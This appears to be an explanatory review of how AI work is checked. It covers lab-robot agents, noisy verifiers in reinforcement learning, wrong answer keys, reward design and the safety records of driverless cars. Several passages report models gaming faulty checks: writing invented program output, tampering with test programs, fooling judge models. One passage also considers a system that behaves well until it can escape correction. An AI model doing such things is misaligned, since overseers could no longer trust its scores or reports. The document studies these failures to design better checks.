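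*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia et al., 2026) addressed this problem by using ordinary laboratory instruments to check an AI agent's work. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs to control a robot arm. After each experimental step, it had to record what it believed had happened before reading the instrument assigned to that step, then record the reading and a verdict.

An agent that writes down its claim before the measurement can't adjust its account to fit the reading, and its overseers get a record of when it was wrong. Wentworth published his prediction before testing his air conditioner for the same reason.

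The agent also kept a store of programs and notes, which it could use in later runs. The researchers gave it five tasks.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Runs that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pour | Pour 20 to 30 g of water, to within 1 g | 3 of 3 |
| Heat | Heat a beaker for five minutes and weigh it again | 2 of 2 |
| Split | Pour 3 or 4 g into each of two dishes, to within 0.5 g | 2 of 5 |
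| Calibrate | Measure the electrical properties of two dishes using a standard solution | 3 of 3 |
| Hydrogel | Mix, heat and measure two conductive gels | 1 of 1 |

The agent failed the Split task at first, and the balance helped it correct its errors. In the third run, it noticed that about 0.8 g of water arrived after it had told the arm to stop pouring. That is more than the permitted error, so a pour could be on target when the agent stopped it and still end up wrong. The agent stored a rule to stop 0.8 g early. In the next two runs, it filled each dish in a single pour and met every criterion.

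In the gel experiment, the agent was about to place a lid that it thought was in the robot's gripper. Camera images showed the lid lying on the bench, so the agent picked it up again, tested its grip and carried on. If the only evidence had been a conductivity reading at the end, a missing lid would have been one of many possible explanations for an odd result.

The final readings were fairly weak evidence that the agent followed the recipe. The two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a gel the researchers made by hand measured 0.71. Published values for similar gels run from 0.01 to 2.2, a range wide enough that it could include a gel with a serious fault. The checks made along the way, on the amounts poured, the stirring, the temperature and the lids, are better evidence.

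Even these checks weren't fully independent of the agent. The hot plate had no computer connection, so the agent wrote a program to read its display from camera images and chose the program's training examples. The program classified 7,388 images, and the agent inspected the 216 that the program flagged. A misreading that wasn't flagged could have gone into the record. The display also showed the temperature of the plate, which may differ from that of the gel. Cameras and a person had to check for spills because the balance doesn't detect them.

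The researchers ran each condition only once, with one bench, one human operator and one AI model. The operator helped with jobs such as changing cables, and the researchers corrected some of the agent's notes between runs. The results show that checking each step with standard instruments is practical, but they can't establish how reliable it is. The researchers never ran the tasks without step checks, so they can't say how many failures the checks prevented.

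Other groups have built similar systems. In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot adjusts the acidity of a solution. The software updates its record of the beaker using readings from a balance and a pH meter instead of assuming that each addition went as planned.

### Four claims in one experiment

Ding and colleagues treat physical measurement as a single tier in their ladder of checks, but a report of an experiment usually contains several claims, and the instrument tests some much more thoroughly than others.

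| Claim | Example from A-Lab | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | The detector recorded a peak at this angle | Calibrate the instrument and repeat the scan |
| What was made | The powder is mostly the target compound | Compare the fit with fits for known compounds, and use a different kind of instrument |
| Whether it is new | Nobody had made this compound before | Search databases and published papers |
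| Why it worked | The new recipe avoided a slow reaction | Change only the supposed cause and measure again |

An instrument directly tests claims about its reading. Using that reading to identify what the robot made also requires assumptions about what else the sample could be, so the critics wanted measurements of chemical composition as well as diffraction.

Measuring a sample cannot show that it is new, because novelty depends on what other people have done, which can change during an experiment. The three compounds that the critics accepted had entered the literature after 2021, the date of the records that Google DeepMind used to train its system for predicting materials. One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but confirming the claim requires searching everything that might contain the compound, perhaps under another name or formula.

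A similar dispute arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials. Researchers made one of them, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, but its atoms were disordered. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a 2026 critique, argues that MatterGen had reproduced a compound from its training data.

*OPERA* asked models to invent 60 optical procedures, then checked separately whether each one ran, whether it worked and whether it was new. Fifty-three ran, and 24 of those performed at least as well as an existing method. Reviewers who compared the 53 with published work assigned 52 to known families of methods and found a partial match for the other. So a procedure could run and work well without being new.

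Explanations are harder to test than results. A-Lab's software improved one recipe, for the compound CaFe₂P₂O₉, by choosing ingredients that avoided two unhelpful intermediate products. The yield rose by about 70%, and this is the only compound the critics did not fault. The team attributes the improvement to the new route leaving much more energy to drive the final reaction. That is plausible, but the different ingredients could also have helped in other ways. The diffraction pattern would look the same whichever explanation is right.

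The team attributed 11 of the 17 failures to slow reactions, and tested this by regrinding failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures. Two more targets appeared to form, which supports the explanation in those cases. But one of the two was Mg₃NiO₄. If the critics are right that the powder was only a random mixture of known oxides, the predicted compound never formed, and the test gives little evidence about why it had failed to form before.

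*LabApprentice* includes a more direct test of an explanation. The agent and robot needed 48 minutes for the second run of the Split task and 22 minutes for the fifth, which had the same target. The researchers thought the agent's stored programs had saved the time, so they repeated the task with an empty store, and it took 79 minutes. They ran this comparison only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but it tests the explanation in a way that timing the original runs more precisely could not.

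## How errors in a check affect training, and how to design rewards

A laboratory that trains an AI on results like those from A-Lab's software will sometimes reward failures. Wei lists low noise among the properties that make a task verifiable, but that doesn't establish how much noise training can tolerate. Experiments with deliberately faulty checks suggest that training can tolerate a lot of random error, but that a single flaw can ruin it if the model learns to exploit that flaw.

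### Random errors

A check's **true-positive rate** is the share of right answers that it passes, and its **false-positive rate** is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the course of training depends mainly on the difference between the two, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

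A perfect check has a J of 1. A coin toss has a J of 0, because it passes right and wrong answers equally often. J is negative when wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

The argument assumes that errors are random, meaning that an answer's chance of passing depends only on whether it is right. It applies to training that scores each answer relative to its group, as DeepSeek's did. Suppose a model gets a question right 25% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7.

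1. The average score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375.
2. Right answers score 0.9 on average, which is 0.525 above the group's average. Wrong answers score 0.2, which is 0.175 below it.
3. The gap between right and wrong answers is 0.525 + 0.175 = 0.7, which is J.
4. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.484 gives right answers an average advantage of about +1.08 and wrong answers about −0.36. Training therefore makes right answers more likely.

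The group's average reward combines the rewards for right and wrong answers, so it lies between the averages for the two kinds. Right answers therefore have a positive average advantage whenever J is positive, even if the check makes many mistakes. When J is zero, both kinds have an average advantage of zero, and training favors neither on average. If the check passed 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J would be −0.1 and training would make the model worse.

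The size of J affects the speed. With a perfect check, the gap between the two advantages in this example would be 2.31 instead of 1.45, so the faulty check slows learning by a little over a third. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

−(learning rate) × (J / standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)²

Only J can change the sign of this expression, so J determines whether training eliminates wrong answers or makes them dominant. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

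To test the theory, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs and randomly reversed some of the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
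| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and almost stopped solving problems when it was slightly negative. The theory predicts that every run with a positive J will eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Gupta and Joshi point out that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so extra steps may never close the gap.

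In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula suggests a reason. When a model is right only 12.8% of the time, a check that passes 70% of wrong answers produces scores with a much larger standard deviation than one that rejects 70% of right answers. Dividing by that larger standard deviation weakens the signal by more than half. Once the model gets most answers right, false negatives weaken the signal more. False positives should therefore slow learning most on hard tasks, where nearly every attempt fails.

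Some models can learn from checks that are wrong very often. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with every score reversed for 40% of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, it still went from solving 4.8% of a standard problem set to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the scores were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed scores, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate, where J is 0.4.

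Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance when they reversed the scores of whole groups of answers. Reversing up to 20% of groups changed the final score of Qwen3 8B by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. These differences are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the model succeeded less often on its first attempt but was as likely as before to succeed at least once in 16 attempts.

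Reversing the scores of just 10% of individual answers did more harm, lowering performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that reversing the scores of a whole group is sometimes harmless. If all 16 answers are right and the check fails all of them, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the check fails only one, training discourages a correct answer.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

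Real checks tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as rejecting an unfamiliar format or accepting anything that looks confident. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the exact answers, so they could track the models' true accuracy as well as the score from a faulty check.

Gupta and Joshi report results for a correct check and two faulty versions, which also passed any answer containing a particular word, "Certainly" in one and "python" in the other. Accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct check and 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault, but fell to 0.6% with the "python" fault.

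The words had such different effects because each went with a different way of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly still worked through the sum as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, so the scores no longer differed and learning stopped. Models that learned to write "python" were rewarded for abandoning the arithmetic and writing something resembling a computer program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such answer gave about −33, when the correct result is 79.637.

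Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the **conditional advantage**, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if a perfect check scored them. In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, right answers had an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. If the trigger appears in four answers and two of them are right, its conditional advantage is about +0.6. If all four are wrong, it is about −0.6.

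Accuracy collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. When the conditional advantage was positive, accuracy usually plateaued. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm, because the model had little chance to learn that they worked.

J can be high before such a collapse because it averages over all wrong answers, and training changes which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a model gets a sum right 25% of the time when it works through it and never when it imitates a program, but the check always passes the imitation. If 10% of its answers imitate a program, 22.5% of all its answers are right. All of those pass, as do about 13% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.87. But imitations score 1 every time, while worked answers score 0.25 on average. Training therefore favours imitation, and accuracy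 falls as imitation spreads, even though J stays positive.

A check that makes fewer errors can be worse for training. One faulty check accepted sums slightly above or below the right answer, which led to a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side. The new check passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, perhaps because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided tolerance. This is a reason to be careful with a rule that accepts 20 to 22 grams from the pouring robot, even though it is stricter than one that accepts 18 to 22.

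Predictable false negatives did less damage. In an extreme case, the check rejected almost every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it otherwise would have. It could improve because it found another way to give right answers, which the check accepted. If a check rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't learn that subject.

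Models exploit only some false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete programming tests raised the training score by 8.4 points and left performance on other tests almost unchanged. In another, eight models could tamper with the program that tested their work, and two learned to. In a third, a language model judged mathematics answers with a yes or no, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. The outcome depends partly on the starting model and on chance, so one successful training run is weak evidence that a check is safe.

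### How often real checks are wrong

Programs that compare an answer with an answer key rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but they reject many right ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, they rejected 7 to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science. Small choices in setup have large effects. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of equivalent forms of the right answer.

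Test suites more often err by accepting bad work. For 28.5% of a sample of programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated search found a change that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. Adding tests to catch bad work can make a suite reject good work instead. When language models wrote tests to fill such gaps, 62% of those tests rejected the correct solution.

Language models used as judges can err in either direction, as these three checks of mathematics answers show. (The reward model's figures come from a different set of answers, so the comparison is rough.)

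| Check | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based comparison with the key | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last two checks have a similar J, but the language model judge is riskier for training because it gives many more false positives. If those false positives share a feature that the model being trained can learn to produce, that model's score can rise without its mathematics improving. In tests on older models, responses with no real content passed 81% of the time with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 6% of the time with OpenAI's o1.

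A more accurate check doesn't always lead to a much better model. Replacing a standard mathematics checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. But very inaccurate judges do harm. In one comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### When most passing work is wrong

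A check can be good enough for training even if passing it is a poor reason to accept a piece of work. Suppose 1% of an AI's attempts at a hard problem are right, and the check passes all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. Its J, the pass rate for right attempts minus the pass rate for wrong ones, is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones pass, so about two thirds of the passing attempts are wrong.

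Training can still make progress, because a right attempt is 50 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. But a person who uses a single passing attempt will usually get a wrong one. If the AI improves until half its attempts are right, the same check will pass 5,000 right attempts and 100 wrong ones, so only about 2% of passing attempts will be wrong. A pass is therefore least reliable on the tasks that are hardest for the AI, which are the ones where people most want help.

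Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this with the example tests that accompany programming problems. On two collections of problems, TACO and CodeContests, the tests caught 88% and 91% of the wrong programs that the model Qwen3-4B wrote. But 65% of the programs that passed on TACO were wrong, compared with 21% on CodeContests. Most of this difference comes from TACO's problems being harder for the model. The figures imply that about 6% of its programs were right on TACO and about 25% on CodeContests.

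The check for logic puzzles was worse. It looked only at the format and a few constraints, so 73% of the answers that passed were wrong. Failing a check was much more reliable evidence than passing one. All the programs and puzzle answers that failed were wrong, because the checks tested things that any right answer must satisfy. Software testers call such checks partial oracles.

### Wrong answer keys

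Even a checker that compares answers with the key perfectly can give the wrong verdict if the key is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval have wrong reference solutions, and about 20% of the labels in a widely used collection of marked mathematical steps are wrong.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found similar errors in work by leading specialists. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The answers were numbers that a model could not easily guess. The researchers avoided asking for formulas and having a language model judge whether two formulas were equivalent, because the judge would have been another source of error.

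GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, though its score looked lower at first. The researchers took several of its apparent errors back to the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra had been right each time. Two other questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted a wider range of answers.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for such problems in six physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed questions in their own fields that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get wrong. In three benchmarks based on published exercises, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the question, the key or the grading program, and four to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. These are equal, but the program gave the model's answer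 a score of zero.

Corrections raised Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, from 47% to 79%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the physicists removed flawed questions, reducing the total from 202 to 116. For this benchmark, they examined only questions on which every attempt had failed. That works well for finding correct answers that were marked wrong, but it can't find errors among the answers that passed, so people who maintain answer keys should also recheck a random sample of those.

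Errors in answer keys do less damage in training than their frequency suggests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the key was the most common answer among a model's attempts. Only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the scores were correct, because most wrong answers don't match a wrong key either. The main harm was that right answers failed too. When another group replaced keys with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A mathematical correction for random noise didn't help, even with the true error rates, but rechecking the keys did.

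### Designing a reward

Suppose a developer wants to train the pouring robot with reinforcement learning, using the kitchen scale to score each pour. The experiments above suggest several precautions.

Before training starts, the developer should try the check on cases whose correct verdict is known. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes this process for an AI agent that operates ordinary computer programs. For each training task, the team alters a successful result into one that is plausible but wrong, which the check should reject. The team also produces a valid result by a different route, which the check should accept. If the check gets either case wrong, the team repairs the task or the check and runs the tests again. For the robot, the wrong result could be 12 grams of water with the gripper pressing on the scale, and the valid alternative could be 20 grams in two separate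 pours.

This kind of testing has benefits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, strengthening the graders for AI agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. But testing a check on a small set of known failures can't rule out a damaging error rate. A check that rejects all of 100 randomly chosen failures could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. In the earlier example, a rate of 2% was enough to make most passing work wrong. Cases designed to fool the check are more informative than the same number of ordinary mistakes.

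The developer also needs a measure that is not part of the reward. Without one, a rising score could mean that the robot is pouring better or that it has found a flaw in the check. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, only the exact answers showed the difference. To check the robot, a person could pour the water from a sample of cups into a measuring cylinder and look for spills.

Training on the trusted measure too can help, but only partly. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with the correct one on every tenth step, models that would have reached a plateau mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required using the correct check on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct working, so they would still have passed the faulty check with a wrong answer. A measure used for training is also no longer independent. In one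 study, models trained against a reasoning model learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger model the researchers used as their standard. A withheld measure should therefore work differently from the reward, rather than just being a larger model of the same type.

Several readings are better than one if they would fail for different reasons. OPERA's separate physical readings sharply reduced false progress, and they worked better kept separate than combined into one number. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine advanced language models provided only about as much information as two independent judges, because the models made many of the same mistakes. A scale, a side view of the water level and a camera pointed at the table are less likely to fail for the same reason.

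Requiring a pour to pass every reading reduces false positives, but each added reading increases false negatives. Suppose each reading passes 20% of bad pours and rejects 5% of good ones, and the errors are independent. One reading then has a J (the share of good pours passed minus the share of bad pours passed) of 0.75. Two readings pass 4% of bad pours and reject about 10% of good ones, which raises J to 0.86. Four readings pass almost no bad pours but reject 19% of good ones, and J falls to 0.81. Four may still be the better choice if the robot might learn to get bad pours past one or two of the readings, since extra false negatives mostly slow training.

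Some readings should only lower the score. A camera image of water on the table shows a spill, but an image of a dry table doesn't rule out water behind the cup. Xu and colleagues built a training method around this asymmetry. It treats a failed answer as wrong and a passing answer as unknown. Training makes failed answers less likely, but this pressure weakens once an answer has become much less likely than it was for the original model. The method also scales each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each of the 12 failures receives a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, there is no penalty, because the group contains no better answer for the model to move towards.

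With this approach, Qwen3-4B's average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9% across five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics. Ordinary training on the same partial checks raised it to 48.9%. A larger model benefited similarly overall, though ordinary training did slightly better on mathematics. In that case, the check was the model's own search for errors, which found only about 9% of its wrong answers.

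Penalties alone don't remove the incentive to hide a failure. They avoid actively rewarding a spill that the camera can't see, but someone still has to move the camera or wipe behind the cup to find it.

Finally, the developer should keep retesting the check on the robot's latest pours as the robot improves, because the check may become worse at catching its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that judged answers without an answer key. It caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Repairs to a check can also go out of date. One group retrained a judge to resist every trick it had found, which prevented all eight collapses it had seen. A new search then found other tricks that worked between 9% and 31% of the time.

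Developers have to audit the check often enough to catch a change while it is happening. When Egashira and colleagues used the check that accepted nearby answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about the first 50 of 500 training steps. A developer who tested the check before training and again at step 100 would have discovered the rise too late, about 50 steps after it happened.

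## How much autonomy to grant when checks are slow, rare or dangerous

A developer who learns too late that a reward was faulty can usually retrain the robot. Mistakes are harder to undo once the robot works in other people's kitchens, or a car drives itself through a city. Being able to see when an AI fails doesn't necessarily make it safe to let the AI work alone. Crashes are easy to see, but regulators and companies still disagree about how much driving driverless cars should do unsupervised.

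### Five features that matter for autonomy

The earlier comparison of ten tasks was mostly about how reliable a check's result is. How much autonomy to grant also depends on what can go wrong before the result arrives, or if it never does.

The first consideration is how much time, effort or money each check takes. If the owner can weigh a cup in a second, she can weigh every cup, so it hardly matters how much she trusts the robot.

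Delay matters because the AI keeps working while people wait. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 loans a day and a bad loan takes 90 days to default. It will have approved 90,000 loans before the lender sees the first result. A loan officer who approves 20 a day would have approved 1,800.

Failures can also be rare. People will notice within an afternoon if a robot spills one cup in ten, but a robot that crushes somebody's fingers once in a million pours could work for years before anybody finds out.

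Only some harm can be undone. The owner can wipe up water, but if a surgeon removes a healthy kidney because an AI misidentified it as diseased, the surgeon can't put it back and expect it to work as before.

Finally, a check may not detect harm to other people. If water leaks through the floor into the flat below, the scale still reads 20 grams, even though the neighbour has to pay to repair the ceiling.

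Pouring water does well on the first four features but can fail the fifth. Car crashes are easy to notice and happen in an instant, but the worst ones are rare and cause permanent harm, often to people outside the car.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a fleet is exactly that dangerous. The chance of a death in any one mile is then F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles in a row without a death is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, its owners need a clean record so long that a fleet this dangerous would achieve it only 5%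 of the time:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

As a shortcut, a record without failures has to be about three times as long as the average gap between the failures people want to rule out, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a robot breaks fewer than one jug in 1,000 pours, people need about 3,000 pours without a breakage.

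The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

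Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. A fleet can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has any about deaths.

This method considers only the miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would put such a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe, and that the driving should be judged by how much it adds to those reasons.

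In a made-up case, a fleet is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who initially saw a 50% chance that the fleet was dangerous should now put it at about 11%, while one who started at 10% should put it at about 1.4%. Because the starting estimate still makes such a difference, the quality of the earlier evidence matters a great deal. According to the post, strong claims about safety also remain hard to prove this way.

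### What the driverless fleets' records show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company compares its cars' crashes with those of average human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Kind of crash | Difference from human drivers | Fewer crashes than expected |
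|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number to build on, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. (The count may still rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report.)

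Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died. The motorcyclist may have been entirely at fault, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human rate also includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, but a fleet with that rate would have no more than one about 21% of the time. National figures are also a poor match for city streets. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths and doesn't report them separately, though its count of serious crashes includes them, which limits how many there can have been.

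Waymo has an interest in these figures, so an outside analysis is useful. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The difference in the overall crash rate was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

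The same study couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Overseers need both figures, since ten crashes could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on the distance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how Tesla removes nearly all the important details from its crash reports, including the account of what happened. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data.

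The evidence from miles is also weaker because Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, including some that have since been replaced. Waymo therefore approves new versions using tests, simulations and a **safety case**, a structured argument that the system's remaining risk is acceptable, rather than relying on the record. In one simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is the kind of earlier evidence the mailing-list post referred to, though it has the usual limits of a simulation.

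The calculation also treats each mile as a separate trial, but cars in a fleet share software and servers. In April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, and its cars stopped across the city, including on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. Millions of uneventful miles provide little evidence about the risk of this kind of failure.

### Harm to people outside the car

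Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always due to excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

One of those stops caused a crash even though no vehicle hit the stopped car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Four vehicles got past it, but a fifth swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

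Waymo reported this crash to the regulator, but its comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The company reasonably argues that counting them for Waymo alone would be unfair, because police records don't count a human driver who causes other people to collide and drives away untouched. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, leaving out these crashes on both sides makes driverless cars look safer than they are.

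Regulators can respond to behaviour before it hurts anyone. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after two incidents, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In one, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone. The other involved highway patrol vehicles, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

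A car that drives into a work zone takes the same risk whether or not a worker is there. Incursions are also much more common than deaths, so the regulator can learn from them sooner. But somebody has to judge how strongly a behaviour is linked to harm. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than people on freeways as they are on city streets, the freeway ban could cause injuries by moving passengers into human-driven cars. Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, so its published comparison covers only surface streets and doesn't show whether this is the case.

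California reduced the autonomy of Waymo's cars only on freeways. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can carry passengers on freeways again.

Corrections need checking too. Waymo updated its software after its cars passed school buses displaying flashing red lights or stop signs. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the federal safety regulator is now asking whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the update.

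### When the direct test is too dangerous to run

Developers can test driverless cars by driving them for many miles, at some risk to the public. For some other tasks, the most informative test could be a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

There is a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients directly measures the outcome people care about, but a bad drug may kill them before anyone learns that it is bad. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients.

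For research that makes AI more capable, the trade-off is fairly gentle. A developer who wants an AI to be good at making money could train it on a pretend trading account, then on a real one, and then on the value of a whole company. Each step is more direct and riskier than the last, but even the riskiest would probably leave the developer able to try again. Vague tasks eventually produce something measurable too, since a good research idea should improve a benchmark score and a good management document should help profits. (The note doesn't claim that making AI more capable is safe. It claims only that collecting this feedback is.)

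Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems far more capable than any person. The most direct test would be to build such a system, give it real power and see what happens. If the research was wrong, there may be nobody left who can correct it. The safe alternative is to have people review the research, but training an AI on their judgments risks producing research that only looks good. If alignment research remains harder to check than capabilities research, AI could speed it up much less, and alignment could come too late even if it is solvable in principle.

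One reader replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with small steps between models. On this view, researchers can test each method on a system only slightly stronger than the last. This is a good reply if failures also appear gradually, but it is weaker if a system behaves well until it can escape correction, because every earlier test would have gone well.

The same reader correctly pointed out that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. But the note is about the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research. Capabilities research can still advance faster if this difficulty slows people and AI equally in alignment.

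The strongest evidence against the note is that some alignment work has safe feedback. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents used benchmarks to reduce failures in small models. Nobody knows how far such results extend to much more capable systems, which the note lists as one of the main points of disagreement.

Engineers approve some things they can't test directly. For example, they can assess a reactor's containment building without causing a meltdown, by testing its materials and parts and relying on well-understood physics. Another reader suggested a similar approach to alignment, in which a different expert vouches for each part of the argument, but wouldn't "bet the world on it". An approach like this needs a theory of how the parts combine, and nobody has one for AI systems that is as dependable as the theory engineers use for concrete walls.

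### When a check is worth its cost

Most decisions about autonomy are less dramatic, and simple arithmetic helps with them. Let p be the chance that a piece of work is bad, L the loss if somebody uses bad work, c the cost of a check and m the share of bad work that the check misses. A check is worthwhile when the expected loss without it is greater than its cost plus the loss from the errors it misses:

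p × L > c + m × p × L

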